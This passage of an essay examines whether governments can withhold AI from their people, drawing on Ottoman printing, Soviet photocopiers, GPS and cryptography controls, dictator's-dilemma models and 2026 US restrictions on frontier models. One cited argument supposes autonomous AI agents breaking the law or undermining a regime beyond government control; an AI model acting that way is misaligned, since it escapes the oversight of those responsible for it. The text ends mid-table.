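A government can't keep AI that answers ordinary questions from its people for long unless it controls their devices. Models that run on a gaming computer can already translate, tutor, and write letters and short programs, and those that run on a household laptop can do so to a lesser extent. People can copy one smuggled model file to any number of machines. The barrier probably delays access by 6 to 12 months for owners of a good gaming card and by one to two years for most other people. The delay could last for decades under North Korean conditions, where the state controls the device, the border and the household.

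As long as a government controls the data centres, it can withhold large-scale uses of AI even if a model file leaks. These uses include running thousands of copies of a model at once, searching every record in a ministry, and having a model work for days on one problem.

A state can also withhold frontier use, although the abilities that count as frontier keep changing. According to Hugging Face, the score of the best open-weight model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. If that continues, within a few years private machines will be able to do most of what only the state's model can do today, except tasks that depend on a large store of facts or a lot of computing. To keep a particular skill from its people, such as finding flaws in software, a government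 would have to block the model files or restrict what private machines can run before then.

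## Technologies that past rulers kept for themselves

Governments have kept useful technologies from their own people before. Some of these restrictions collapsed within a few years, and others have never ended. They also differ in who had the technology, how the ruler kept others from using it, what ended the restriction and what harm it did. The case of Ottoman printing has the longest and most disputed history.

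### Guns quickly, printing slowly

The Ottoman Empire first encountered firearms in the 1380s. Within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them, and by the mid-sixteenth century most Janissaries carried one, according to *Guns and Books* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009). The government forbade the general public to use guns, but then undermined the ban by hiring and arming unemployed young men when it needed more soldiers for its campaigns. When a campaign ended, some of them could find no other work and joined bandits or the uprisings in Anatolia around 1600. The sultans still kept buying guns, because guns helped soldiers win territory and collect taxes.

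Printing with movable type began in Germany around 1450. Jews expelled from Spain opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, but both groups printed in their own alphabets. Muslims who read Turkish, Arabic or Persian used handwritten books and a few printed imports.

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, and his partner Said Efendi permission to print in Turkish. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces a translation of the decree, which allows dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, astronomy and logic, but excludes Islamic law, commentary on the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet and theology. Three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge had to oversee the proofreading. The first book, a dictionary, came out in 1729, almost 280 years after printing began in Germany.

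Müteferrika published only 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and his successors added 16 by the end of the century. *Imperial Rule and Long-Run Development* (Popescu and Popa, 2022) cites an estimate of 142 books from 1726 to 1838. Printers in western Europe had published about 30,000 different books by 1500.

### Why a sultan might give up the gains from printing

Printing should have made the Ottoman Empire richer and increased the sultan's tax revenue. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that it would also have weakened the religious scholars who persuaded people to pay their taxes.

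A ruler collects taxes more cheaply if people believe he has a right to them. Ottoman scholars preached the Friday sermon in the sultan's name, taught, judged disputes and gave legal opinions. The most famous of them, Ebu's-su'ud, the empire's chief jurisconsult (its highest religious authority) in the sixteenth century, ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could rise to half if the land could support it. The scholars' influence depended on their control of learning. A student read a text aloud to a teacher, who certified that the student understood it. Cheap printed books would have let people learn without that teacher, and they might then have turned against the scholars, as Protestants with printed pamphlets turned against the Pope.

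In the theory's formula, the ruler's revenue is proportional to θ × e^(γθ), where θ is the size of the economy compared with its size without printing, and γ measures how printing affects his ability to collect taxes. γ is negative if printing weakens that ability. If unrestricted printing would double the economy and γ is −0.8, it would cut the share he can collect by 55%, leaving him with 10% less revenue than under a ban. He does best by allowing only enough printing to enlarge the economy by a quarter, which cuts his share by 18% but raises his revenue by about 2% compared with a ban. If unrestricted printing would still double the economy but γ is below −1, he does best with a complete ban. If γ is above −0.5, he does best with no restrictions.

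Nobody has measured γ for the Ottoman Empire, so these numbers only illustrate the argument. But the 1727 decree looks like the middle case, because it allowed books that threatened the scholars little but not books on the subjects their authority rested on.

Coşgel and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Europe's rulers accepted printing sooner. By the late thirteenth century the Church had lost much of its power to legitimise kings, and universities were producing books outside its control. Printers could also move from one state to another. By 1480 western Europe had over 110 presses. In Istanbul, the religious hierarchy became corrupt and closed to outsiders during the seventeenth century, and half of the 58 chief jurisconsults appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families. The sultans came to rely more on provincial notables, whose influence came from land and family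 connections and did not depend on handwritten books.

*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) extends the argument to Tsarist Russia, where nobles who lived off serf agriculture held key posts in the bureaucracy. Industry spread there late in the nineteenth century, after landowners had lost some of their hold on those posts. Both histories fit the theory, but this is weak evidence for it, because a theory built to explain a delay will usually fit that delay.

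### Whether there was a ban

According to many histories, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in the 1480s, on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Nobody has produced either decree. A writer in 1911 mentioned the earlier one as if it existed, but a critic replied in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts issued before 1553.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing to André Thevet, a French priest who published it in 1584 without evidence. Blair (2023), in a tribute to Schwartz, describes Thevet as an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic. According to her summary in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz concluded that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that Europeans spread the story because it helped them explain the supposed inferiority of Ottomans.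 In 1588 Sultan Murad III even ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

Pearse disagrees, and thinks the 1727 decree shows that Muslims had not been free to print before, whatever legal form the obstacle took. A French traveller wrote in the sixteenth century that Jewish printers in the empire were not permitted to print Turkish or Arabic. But Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner of war, denied that there was any prohibition. He wrote that the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of copyists, and put their number in Istanbul at 90,000.

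Other historians attribute the delay to causes outside the palace. Sabev (2018), in *Waiting for Müteferrika*, blames it mainly on the lack of a capable printer whom the authorities trusted. According to Çalışkan, many historians now accept low demand for printed books as an explanation, though she thinks it needs another look. There was also some printing in Arabic script before Müteferrika. Sabev (2025), in *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?*, found block-printed poll tax receipts from the 1690s, which were either ordered by the government or made by forgers.

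Some Ottoman religious scholars supported printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior judges helped revive the press after Müteferrika died, and that a professor at a religious college became the first director of the Imperial Press in 1797. This is evidence against the view that scholars were determined to defend manuscripts, but it is weaker evidence about the scholars of 1500, who had a stronger monopoly to lose.

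The small output after 1727 suggests that low demand mattered a great deal. If a ban had been the main obstacle, Müteferrika's permission should have led to more than the 33 books published over the next seven decades. Part of the reason for the low output is that the state still excluded religious books, which were probably the best sellers. It lifted that exclusion in 1802, and in the decade after 1831 new and existing presses published 278 books, of which 22% were religious. Some official restriction on Muslim printers probably existed, but it lasted so long partly because few people were trying to get around it.

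### What late printing cost

Historians generally put literacy in the Ottoman Empire at 2 to 3% as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30% in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Popescu and Popa tried to measure the effect of Ottoman rule by comparing Romanian counties on either side of the old border between Ottoman and Austrian Habsburg territory. Places close to the border should have been similar in other ways, so a jump in literacy there probably reflects who ruled them. Around 1864, literacy was about 20 percentage points lower on the formerly Ottoman side, according to the researchers' own summary on Broadstreet, *Ottoman Governance and Development*. The gap shrank to about 11 points in 1880, 7.5 in 1948 and 2 in 1992.

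The gap was wider in Yugoslavia. Popescu and Nikolić, in *When do imperial legacies fade?*, compared places along the border of 1739 and found that literacy in 1931 was about 41 points lower on the Ottoman side. Mass schooling after the Second World War reduced it sharply in Orthodox Christian areas, but the gap persisted in Muslim districts with comparable schools. Popescu and Nikolić attribute this to families' resistance to state schooling.

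These findings show that Ottoman rule harmed education, but they are much weaker evidence about printing. A border separates two whole systems of government, with different schools, taxes and landowners. Most people in the Romanian counties were Christians whose language did not use Arabic script, so a restriction on Arabic printing would not have stopped them from printing their own books. Popescu and Popa find that presses arrived later in places under longer Ottoman rule, and that Romanians who lived near an early press were more literate in 1930. But presses tended to open in richer towns, which would have had more readers anyway.

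### Soviet copying machines

The Soviet government could control copying more closely than any sultan could, because it owned nearly every office that might have a copying machine. Vladimir Fridkin, a physicist in Moscow, built a working photocopier in 1953. He later said that officials had it destroyed a few years afterwards because people could use it to copy forbidden texts. When photocopiers later became common in Soviet institutes, managers kept them in locked rooms and recorded who copied what, under the supervision of security departments that answered to the KGB, the Soviet security service.

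Typewriters were harder to control because private citizens could buy them. Investigators could still match a page to a machine by the wear on its letters, and the KGB collected type samples from offices. In 1983, Romania's communist government made owners register their typewriters with the police.

In the Soviet Union, banned writing circulated as samizdat, meaning "self-published". A typist put carbon paper between thin sheets and got perhaps five legible copies at once. If every recipient did the same, one manuscript could become 625 copies after four rounds. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin about arrests and trials, ran to more than 60 issues from 1968 to the early 1980s, though the KGB kept arresting its editors. The KGB also pursued typists. In 1973 it questioned Elizaveta Voronyanskaya, who had typed for the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, until she revealed where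 she had hidden a copy of *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the prison camps. Solzhenitsyn then authorised its publication in Paris.

The Soviet Interior Ministry relaxed its rules on photocopiers in 1989, about three decades after officials destroyed Fridkin's machine. Samizdat, banned writing that people copied and shared, had circulated for most of that time, so it alone did not end the controls. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had already loosened censorship, which left little reason to restrict photocopiers. The controls also wasted the time of scientists and engineers, who had to ask permission to copy an article, but nobody has a good estimate of the loss.

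### North Korean radios

North Korea limits what its people can hear by controlling their radios. Manufacturers or technicians fix the tuning of radios sold there so that they pick up only state stations. People who bring in a foreign radio must register it so that officials can fix and seal the dial, and inspectors visit homes to check the seals. People can be sent to a labour camp for listening to foreign broadcasts.

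North Korean defectors describe breaking the seal on a radio and replacing it before an inspection, or keeping a sealed radio for inspectors and a smuggled Chinese one for themselves. Ordinary listening is difficult to detect from outside because a radio can receive signals without sending any. The restriction is still in force after decades. It deprives people of news more than of income, so maintaining it costs the government little. In 2025 the United States and South Korea made the government's work easier by cutting much of their broadcasting into the North.

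### Bombs, satellites and ciphers

States have withheld other technologies for military reasons, mostly from foreigners. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed secrets to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. No government has let its citizens own one, and no citizen is known to have built one in secret.

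Building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium as well as a design. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment takes large, specialised plants that a household could not build or hide. Ordinary people lose nothing by not owning a bomb, but they might have lost something if governments had also kept nuclear power to themselves. In 1954 the US Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence.

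The American military gave the public a less accurate version of the Global Positioning System (GPS) than it kept for itself. A GPS receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing the signal. From 1990 the military deliberately varied the timing of the signals, so that civilian positions could be off by about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error.

The government soon began working around its own degradation of the civilian GPS signal. During the Gulf War of 1991 the army was short of military receivers, so many soldiers carried civilian ones, and the military switched the degradation off. The US Coast Guard later placed receivers at exactly known positions, measured the error there and broadcast corrections to ships and everyone else nearby. On 1 May 2000 President Bill Clinton ended the degradation, which made civilian positions up to ten times as accurate.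 By then the military could deny the signal in a particular region, so it lost little.

Governments lost control of strong cryptography more completely, because it consists of mathematics and software. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT discovered the same method in 1977 and published it.

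The United States tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country. Software companies could use long keys in products sold at home, but generally only 40-bit keys in products for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free in 1991, and copies reached other countries almost immediately. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which Americans could legally send abroad.

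The US government lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak keys that had been allowed for export. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick some of those sites into using them. France also restricted its own people, who needed permission to use strong encryption until the late 1990s.

### Four features of a technology that escapes

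Four features help explain why some of these restrictions held and others failed. A technology is harder to withhold if it is easy to copy, if people can use it out of sight, or if a foreign supplier offers it. A ruler also has less reason to withhold a technology that becomes more useful to him when many people have it.

| Technology | Copies itself cheaply? | Usable out of sight? | More useful to the ruler when many have it? | Foreign supplier? | How long the restriction held |
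|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (Ottoman public) | No | Yes | No: rebels get them too | Yes | Leaking badly by about 1600 |
| Printing in Arabic script | Books yes, presses no | Books yes, presses no | Yes for trade; perhaps no for religious support | Yes, in Italy | Almost 280 years |
| Soviet photocopiers | Pages yes, machines no | No, though typewriters were | Yes for offices; no for censorship | Yes | About 30 years |
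| Tunable radios in North Korea | No, but one broadcast serves any number | Yes | No | Yes | Still in force |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | Rarely, and only for states | 4 years against other states; still in force against citizens |
| Accurate GPS | No, but one signal serves any number | Yes | Yes | Partly: Russia had a system | About 10 years |
| Strong cryptography | Yes | Yes | Yes for commerce; no for spying | Yes | Leaked from the start; mostly lifted in 2000 |
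| AI on personal machines | Yes | Yes | Yes for the economy; no for censorship | Yes | |
| AI in data centres | Weights yes, compute no | No | Same, while the ruler needs productive people | Yes, unless the state blocks it | |

Nuclear weapons have none of the four features, and governments have never lost control of them to citizens. Cryptography has nearly all of them, and people got around the controls on it immediately. Three of the features favour radio listeners in North Korea, at least in part, but the government forbids people to have the radios and searches homes to enforce the ban. Ottoman restrictions on printing lasted much longer than the technology's features would suggest, probably because demand was low.

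These few famous cases cannot prove a rule. They also leave out any technology that a state has successfully hidden, because nobody outside would know about it. GCHQ's method would be missing too if nobody at MIT had found it independently.

How easily a state could keep AI to itself depends on where the model runs. A small open-weight model on a laptop resembles PGP, encryption software that people could copy and run on their own computers. A model that needs a data centre is closer to an enriched-uranium bomb, because a copy of the file is of little use without the chips, just as a bomb design is of little use without an enrichment plant. The comparison is imperfect because chips, unlike enriched uranium, are ordinary consumer goods.

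The American GPS policy is a closer precedent for a government that gives its people a weak chatbot and keeps a strong one for itself. Civilian users corrected the degraded signal by measuring its error at a known point. Users of a weak model usually have no such reference. A student can't tell where a stronger model would have given a better answer unless she can use that model or check the answers elsewhere.

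### Technologies that still needed people

None of these technologies could replace the labour of the people kept from using it. Without printing, a sultan had fewer literate subjects and so less trade to tax. The Soviet state locked up its photocopiers but still depended on the engineers who had to wait to use them. Each ruler therefore bore some of the loss from exclusion, though he might accept it to stay in power.

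Guns came closest to freeing rulers from their dependence on other people. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin point out in their work on firearms that one soldier with a gun could enforce tax collection better than several with swords, so a ruler needed fewer men for the same force. He still needed soldiers, and the peasants who grew the crops he taxed.

AI could go further by doing the work itself. If it could write reports, design machines and run the tax office, a government would depend less on its people's abilities and so lose less when they fell behind. Soviet leaders had to weigh the danger of leaving photocopiers unlocked against the needs of the offices that used them. A state whose offices ran on AI could keep the photocopiers locked without slowing the work.

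## Why a government would restrict AI or share it

A government deciding whether to let its people use AI faces the same kind of choice as the Soviet officials who locked up photocopiers, but the stakes are higher whether it restricts AI or shares it.

If a government shares AI with its population, workers and firms produce more and the government taxes the extra output. The army, ministries and laboratories can also hire people who have learned to use AI at work. Developers with millions of paying customers can afford the next training run. These gains strengthen the country against its rivals, because weapons and scientific discoveries come partly from its firms and universities.

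Sharing AI also gives people a source of information that the government does not write. A small opposition group could use AI to translate leaflets, keep accounts, plan a campaign or find flaws in police software, jobs it could rarely afford to hire anyone for. Criminals get the same help, so even governments on good terms with their people worry about misuse. A ruler also faces danger from inside the ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps the ruler in power. If AI enriches people outside that group, they can pay for a rival. If it makes some insiders less useful, those insiders may stop being loyal.

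### The dictator's dilemma

Political scientists call this choice the dictator's dilemma when it concerns communication technology. *Corrupting the Cybercommons* defines it as a trade-off that autocrats cannot escape, because their countries need the technology to develop and trade, but it threatens their regimes.

George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, described the dilemma in his 1986 speech *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He argued that Eastern bloc leaders had an "agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technological progress required and falling further behind the West. He doubted that they really had a choice, and called China's attempt to release the talents of a billion people a "fascinating test" of whether a closed society could open.

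Early statistics seemed to support him. Kedzie (1995), in *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity*, repeatedly found a link between a country's level of democracy and its connection to electronic networks. But this link does not show which came first. According to *Paving the Road to Democracy or Unleashing Big Brother?*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, democratic leaders extend the internet more readily than dictators do, so democracy may have produced the networks. PRIO adds that researchers still know little about why the internet flourishes in some dictatorships and barely exists in others.

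China is the hardest case for the theory. It connected to the internet in 1994. By official figures, it had fewer than a million users in 1997 and more than a billion by the end of 2024, and its economy grew more than tenfold between 1994 and 2024. The Communist Party censored the network throughout and is still in power. A government can therefore have mass internet use, fast growth and censorship together, so Shultz's dilemma, in its strict form, is wrong.

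A weaker form of the argument still holds. China did have to let its people online. It spends money on censors and filters, and its researchers lose time reaching foreign sites. Its economy might have grown faster without these controls, though nobody can measure by how much. China also had a huge domestic market in which local companies could replace the foreign services it blocked. Iran, which is much smaller, lost trade and jobs when it cut its internet connection.

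The best evidence on why censorship helped governments comes from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021). It combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with data on the spread of 3G mobile networks, and compares how opinion changed as coverage grew in different regions. On average, people approved of their government less once they had mobile internet, partly because they learned about real corruption. The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the state censored newspapers and television but not the internet. Some people in censored countries may have been afraid to tell interviewers their real opinion, so the internet may have had more effect there than the surveys show.

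The term "dictator's dilemma" also refers to a different problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument that repression can make a ruler less secure because people hide their discontent from him. A ruler could learn what people worry about from a public chatbot that stores every question, but only if they don't know or don't care that he is reading.

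### Why some rulers blocked railways

The dictator's dilemma concerns information, but rulers can have a more general reason to resist technology. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a new technology can make a ruler easier to replace even if it makes the country richer. They call this the political replacement effect.

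New technology could weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also create unrest in new places. A ruler who knows which regions are dangerous can concentrate his soldiers there, but after a big economic change he has to spread them over the whole country. And a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to the country as it is, which may not help him once the country changes.

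In their mathematical model, a ruler first decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace him, at a cost that depends partly on chance. His advantage over challengers is μ if he allows the technology and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1. He keeps power with probability ½ + μ if he allows it and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens know that a new ruler would bring them the output they are missing. Both probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. He blocks the technology if the second probability is greater than α times the first.

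The table applies this rule to a technology that raises output by 5% (α = 1.05), with γ = 2. These values are only illustrative.

| Ruler's advantage, μ | Keeps power if he allows it | Keeps power if he blocks it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (weak) | 55% | 55% | Allows it, for the extra revenue |
| 0.2 (middling) | 70% | 85% | Blocks it |
| 0.5 (secure) | 100% | 100% | Allows it, for the extra revenue |

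Rulers with a moderately secure hold on power are the ones who block new technology. They are secure enough to survive their people's disappointment at going without it, but not the upheaval it would bring. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that blocking is more likely when office brings large rents, such as income from land worked by serfs. It is less likely when workers are well educated, or when a foreign enemy threatens, because a backward country is easier to invade.

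Their main examples are Russia and Austria-Hungary. Russia built only one railway line during Tsar Nikolai I's 30-year reign. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia began building railways on a large scale after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. The fears were reasonable, since industrial growth brought unrest in the cities and then the revolution of 1905. Landowners in Britain and, after the 1850s, Germany felt secure and let industry grow.

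Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative", and their own figures are a reason for caution. On an index of manufacturing per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Austria-Hungary and Spain both stood at 11 in 1860 and Italy at 10, but the article has no case study of a ruler blocking industry in Spain or Italy. Russia rose only from 8 in 1860 to 20 in 1913, although its government had promoted railways for half a century. Countries can evidently fall behind for reasons other than a ruler blocking industry. It is also easy to decide afterwards that a ruler who allowed industry must have felt secure.

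### A ruler's sum

A simple inequality brings the two arguments together. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured most of its terms. A ruler opens access to AI if

t·g + c > d·V

The left side is the ruler's yearly gain from opening access, as a share of GDP. Here g is the gain in output from public use, t is the share of that gain he collects in tax, and c is the money he saves by no longer enforcing a ban. On the right side, d is how much public access adds to his yearly chance of losing power, and V is what office is worth to him, in years of GDP. The largest d he will accept is the left side divided by V.

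A ruler who regarded all tax revenue, 30% of GDP a year, as his own and discounted each future year by 15% would value office at V = 0.3 / 0.15 = 2. The table uses that value and a tax share of 30%. To show the size of the risk, it also assumes that the ruler already has a 5% chance of losing power each year, and so a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

| Case | g | c | Largest d he accepts | Chance of lasting ten years at that d |
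|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use raises output by 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 percentage points | 55% |
| The same, and a ban is expensive | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.25 percentage points | 52% |
| Public use raises output by 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 percentage points | 59% |

In the first case, the ruler opens access only if doing so adds less than 0.75 points to his yearly risk. If enforcing a ban costs 1% of GDP, the limit rises to 1.25 points. Iran's blackout losses would count under g because they were lost output, not under c, which covers things like border guards, inspectors and filtering equipment.

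The tax rate matters less than it seems, because a ruler who takes a bigger share of output gains more from public AI but also loses more if he falls from power. If he values office only for its revenue, the two effects cancel, and with c = 0 the limit is g times his discount rate (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075). Fear of punishment matters more. A ruler who expects prison or death if he falls might put V at 4, which halves every limit in the table.

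A foreign threat gives the ruler a reason to share AI. If keeping AI from the public left the army and the laboratories so far behind that the yearly chance of a fatal defeat rose by half a percentage point, the ruler could accept half a point more risk at home from sharing it. The limit in the first case would then be 1.25 points, even with no saving on enforcement.

### When the state's own AI does the work

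In the table's last case, g falls from 5% to 1%, and the ruler will accept only a fifth as much risk. This could happen even if AI had become more useful, because g counts only the output lost if the public cannot use AI. That loss shrinks as state-run AI gets better at doing the work. Suppose AI could raise a country's output by 5%, and state-run systems in factories, farms and offices could supply four-fifths of that by themselves. Public access would then add only 1%.

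If the limit is 0.15 percentage points, uncertainty alone may be enough to keep the ban in place. No ruler can estimate his yearly chance of losing power to within a tenth of a point, and a cautious one would keep the ban if he could not rule out a risk of half a point.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a ruler cannot earn income from a new technology while keeping it from citizens, because the ruler's only income from it is the tax on what they produce with it. A tsar, for example, could not collect the gains from railways without the merchants and workers who used them. Acemoglu and Robinson's result about rents comes closest to the case of a ruler who does not need citizens to use the technology, since the ruler there has an income that does not depend on it.

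Oil-rich countries offer some evidence about rulers with that kind of income. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue that many dictators tolerate a partly free press because newspapers expose bad officials, which helps the dictator make his bureaucrats work. A dictator with oil needs good administration less, so he gains less from a free press. Comparing countries over time, they find that media are less free where there is more oil, especially in non-democracies. Chatbots differ from newspapers, but the same reasoning applies, because a ruler who needs less from people has less reason to tolerate what they might do with information.

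AI may also make a ban cheaper to enforce. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed to watch a population. That lowers the enforcement cost c, so a government saves less by opening access. Better models on private laptops raise c again, because the government has more to search for.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI makes authoritarian states safer. It argues that a regime can frighten people into obedience but not autonomous AI agents, which may break the law or undermine the regime. It also argues that regimes whose legitimacy depends on economic growth will be in danger if growth fails, or if AI succeeds and leaves many citizens redundant and angry. Both points suggest that a ruler who keeps AI to himself takes on risks that the inequality leaves out. The first holds only if governments fail to control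 AI agents, and it applies just as much to agents that citizens use. The second is stronger, because a ban on public use would not stop the state's own AI from taking people's jobs.

### Why filter instead of ban

A ruler can also give people a filtered chatbot like those that China registers. The theory in *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) helps explain the appeal. It holds that dictators now last mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, and that people judge competence by their living standards, propaganda and what an informed elite can publish. A total ban on chatbots lowers living standards and is hard to hide, while a filter removes the most damaging answers and leaves people with a useful service for which the government can take some credit.

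Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the output gain, costs 0.1% of GDP to run, and cuts the added yearly risk from 1 percentage point to 0.2. Let t = 0.3, V = 2 and c = 0. These numbers are again invented. The ruler's yearly net gain over a total ban, in percent of GDP, is as follows.

| Output gain from public use | Total ban | Filtered access | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
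| 1% | 0 | −0.26 | −1.7 |

With the larger gain, the ruler rejects open access but prefers a filter to a ban. With the smaller one, even a filter leaves him worse off than a ban. Given these numbers, he switches to a ban when g falls below about 2.1%. A government that filters public access to AI today might therefore ban it later, without any change in its politics, once its own systems do enough of the work.

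Filters are preferable only if they work. The finding that 3G did not hurt governments that censored the internet suggests that they can work, though it concerns websites and social media. If filters leaked badly, filtered access would carry nearly the same risk as open access, and the choice would again depend on the original inequality. *Corrupting the Cybercommons* describes a shift from suppressing social media to using it for the regime's own purposes. If a regime did the same with AI, and a state chatbot made its users more loyal, d would be negative and the ruler would want everyone to have the chatbot.

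### Why elected governments calculate differently

Elected leaders also have reason to dislike well-informed citizens. Guriev and colleagues found that governing parties in Europe lost votes as 3G spread, while populist opposition parties gained them. But office is worth less to an elected leader, who normally keeps her freedom and property after losing it. If V were 0.2 instead of 2, the first limit would be 7.5 percentage points instead of 0.75. She could also lose votes by banning AI, since people who use it every day would know who had taken it away.

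She cannot decide alone, either. Companies want customers, and they can lobby, sue and complain to the press. Courts can overrule her. In the United States, these constraints held only partly in 2026.

The American government said it was worried about misuse, especially hacking. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Critics objected quickly (Combs 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June.

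The Trump administration kept its influence. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews's copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials make requests that companies find hard to refuse. A June executive order had described government vetting of new models, for up to 30 days before release, as voluntary.

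In a separate dispute, President Donald Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, partly on constitutional grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. They also describe a surge in public use of Claude, whereas an autocrat who punishes a company rarely has to worry that it will gain customers as a result.

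American law does not yet specify when the government may withhold a model from the public. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticises the executive's power to penalise an AI company without a specific statute or published reasons. It cites no rule that would stop a future administration from punishing a company whose models it considered biased. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally distrusts regulation, but a White House official, Emil Michael, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate.

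Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model. The judge would need evidence of an imminent threat to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The threshold is high, and Anthropic would itself be subject to the law. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government itself halt dangerous models. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to keep AI from the public for political reasons, but would also slow the response to a real danger.

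## What happens to incomes when only the state has AI

A government that keeps AI from its people still has to decide what to use it for, and people's incomes depend on that choice as well as on the ban. It could use AI only for surveillance, hacking and weapons. It could also use AI in state firms and offices to do work that people would otherwise do. Or it could let the public use filtered AI while keeping the strongest models for officials.

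### AI for security alone

If only the security services use AI, most people's wages hardly change. Civilian firms produce what they did before, and few people lose a job to a model. But the state has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and in a country with regular power cuts, its electricity use leaves less for everyone else. Schools and clinics get nothing from this spending and may lose part of their budgets to it. Even when the state's technical work earns money, as North Korea's hacking and overseas IT work do, the government keeps most of it.

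The country also misses out on growth. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth in countries that use it freely. After ten years, an economy without it is about 9% smaller than it could have been. People there are no poorer than before, but their exporters have to compete with foreign firms whose costs have fallen.

### AI in state firms and offices

When the state uses AI to produce goods and services, AI competes with workers. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

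output = K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6

Here K is capital, such as machines, buildings and land. L is the number of people at work, and M is the number of AI workers, each of which can do anything a person can. With these exponents, 60% of income goes to workers and 40% to the owners of capital when there is no AI. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses the same kind of formula without M.

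In a competitive labour market, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces, which here is 0.6 × (K / (L + M))^0.4. The wage therefore depends only on the amount of capital per worker, counting both people and AI as workers. People's share of income is the wage times L, divided by output, which equals 0.6 × L / (L + M).

Suppose 10 people work with a fixed amount of capital. Adding 10 AI workers halves the capital per worker. The wage falls to 0.5^0.4, or 76%, of its original level, and people's share of income falls to 0.6 × 10/20, or 30%. With 90 AI workers, each worker has a tenth of the original capital per worker, the wage falls to 0.1^0.4, or 40%, of its original level, and people's share falls to 6%. The table sets output without AI at 100 and ignores the cost of chips and power.

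| | No AI | 10 AI workers | 90 AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100.0 | 151.6 | 398.1 |
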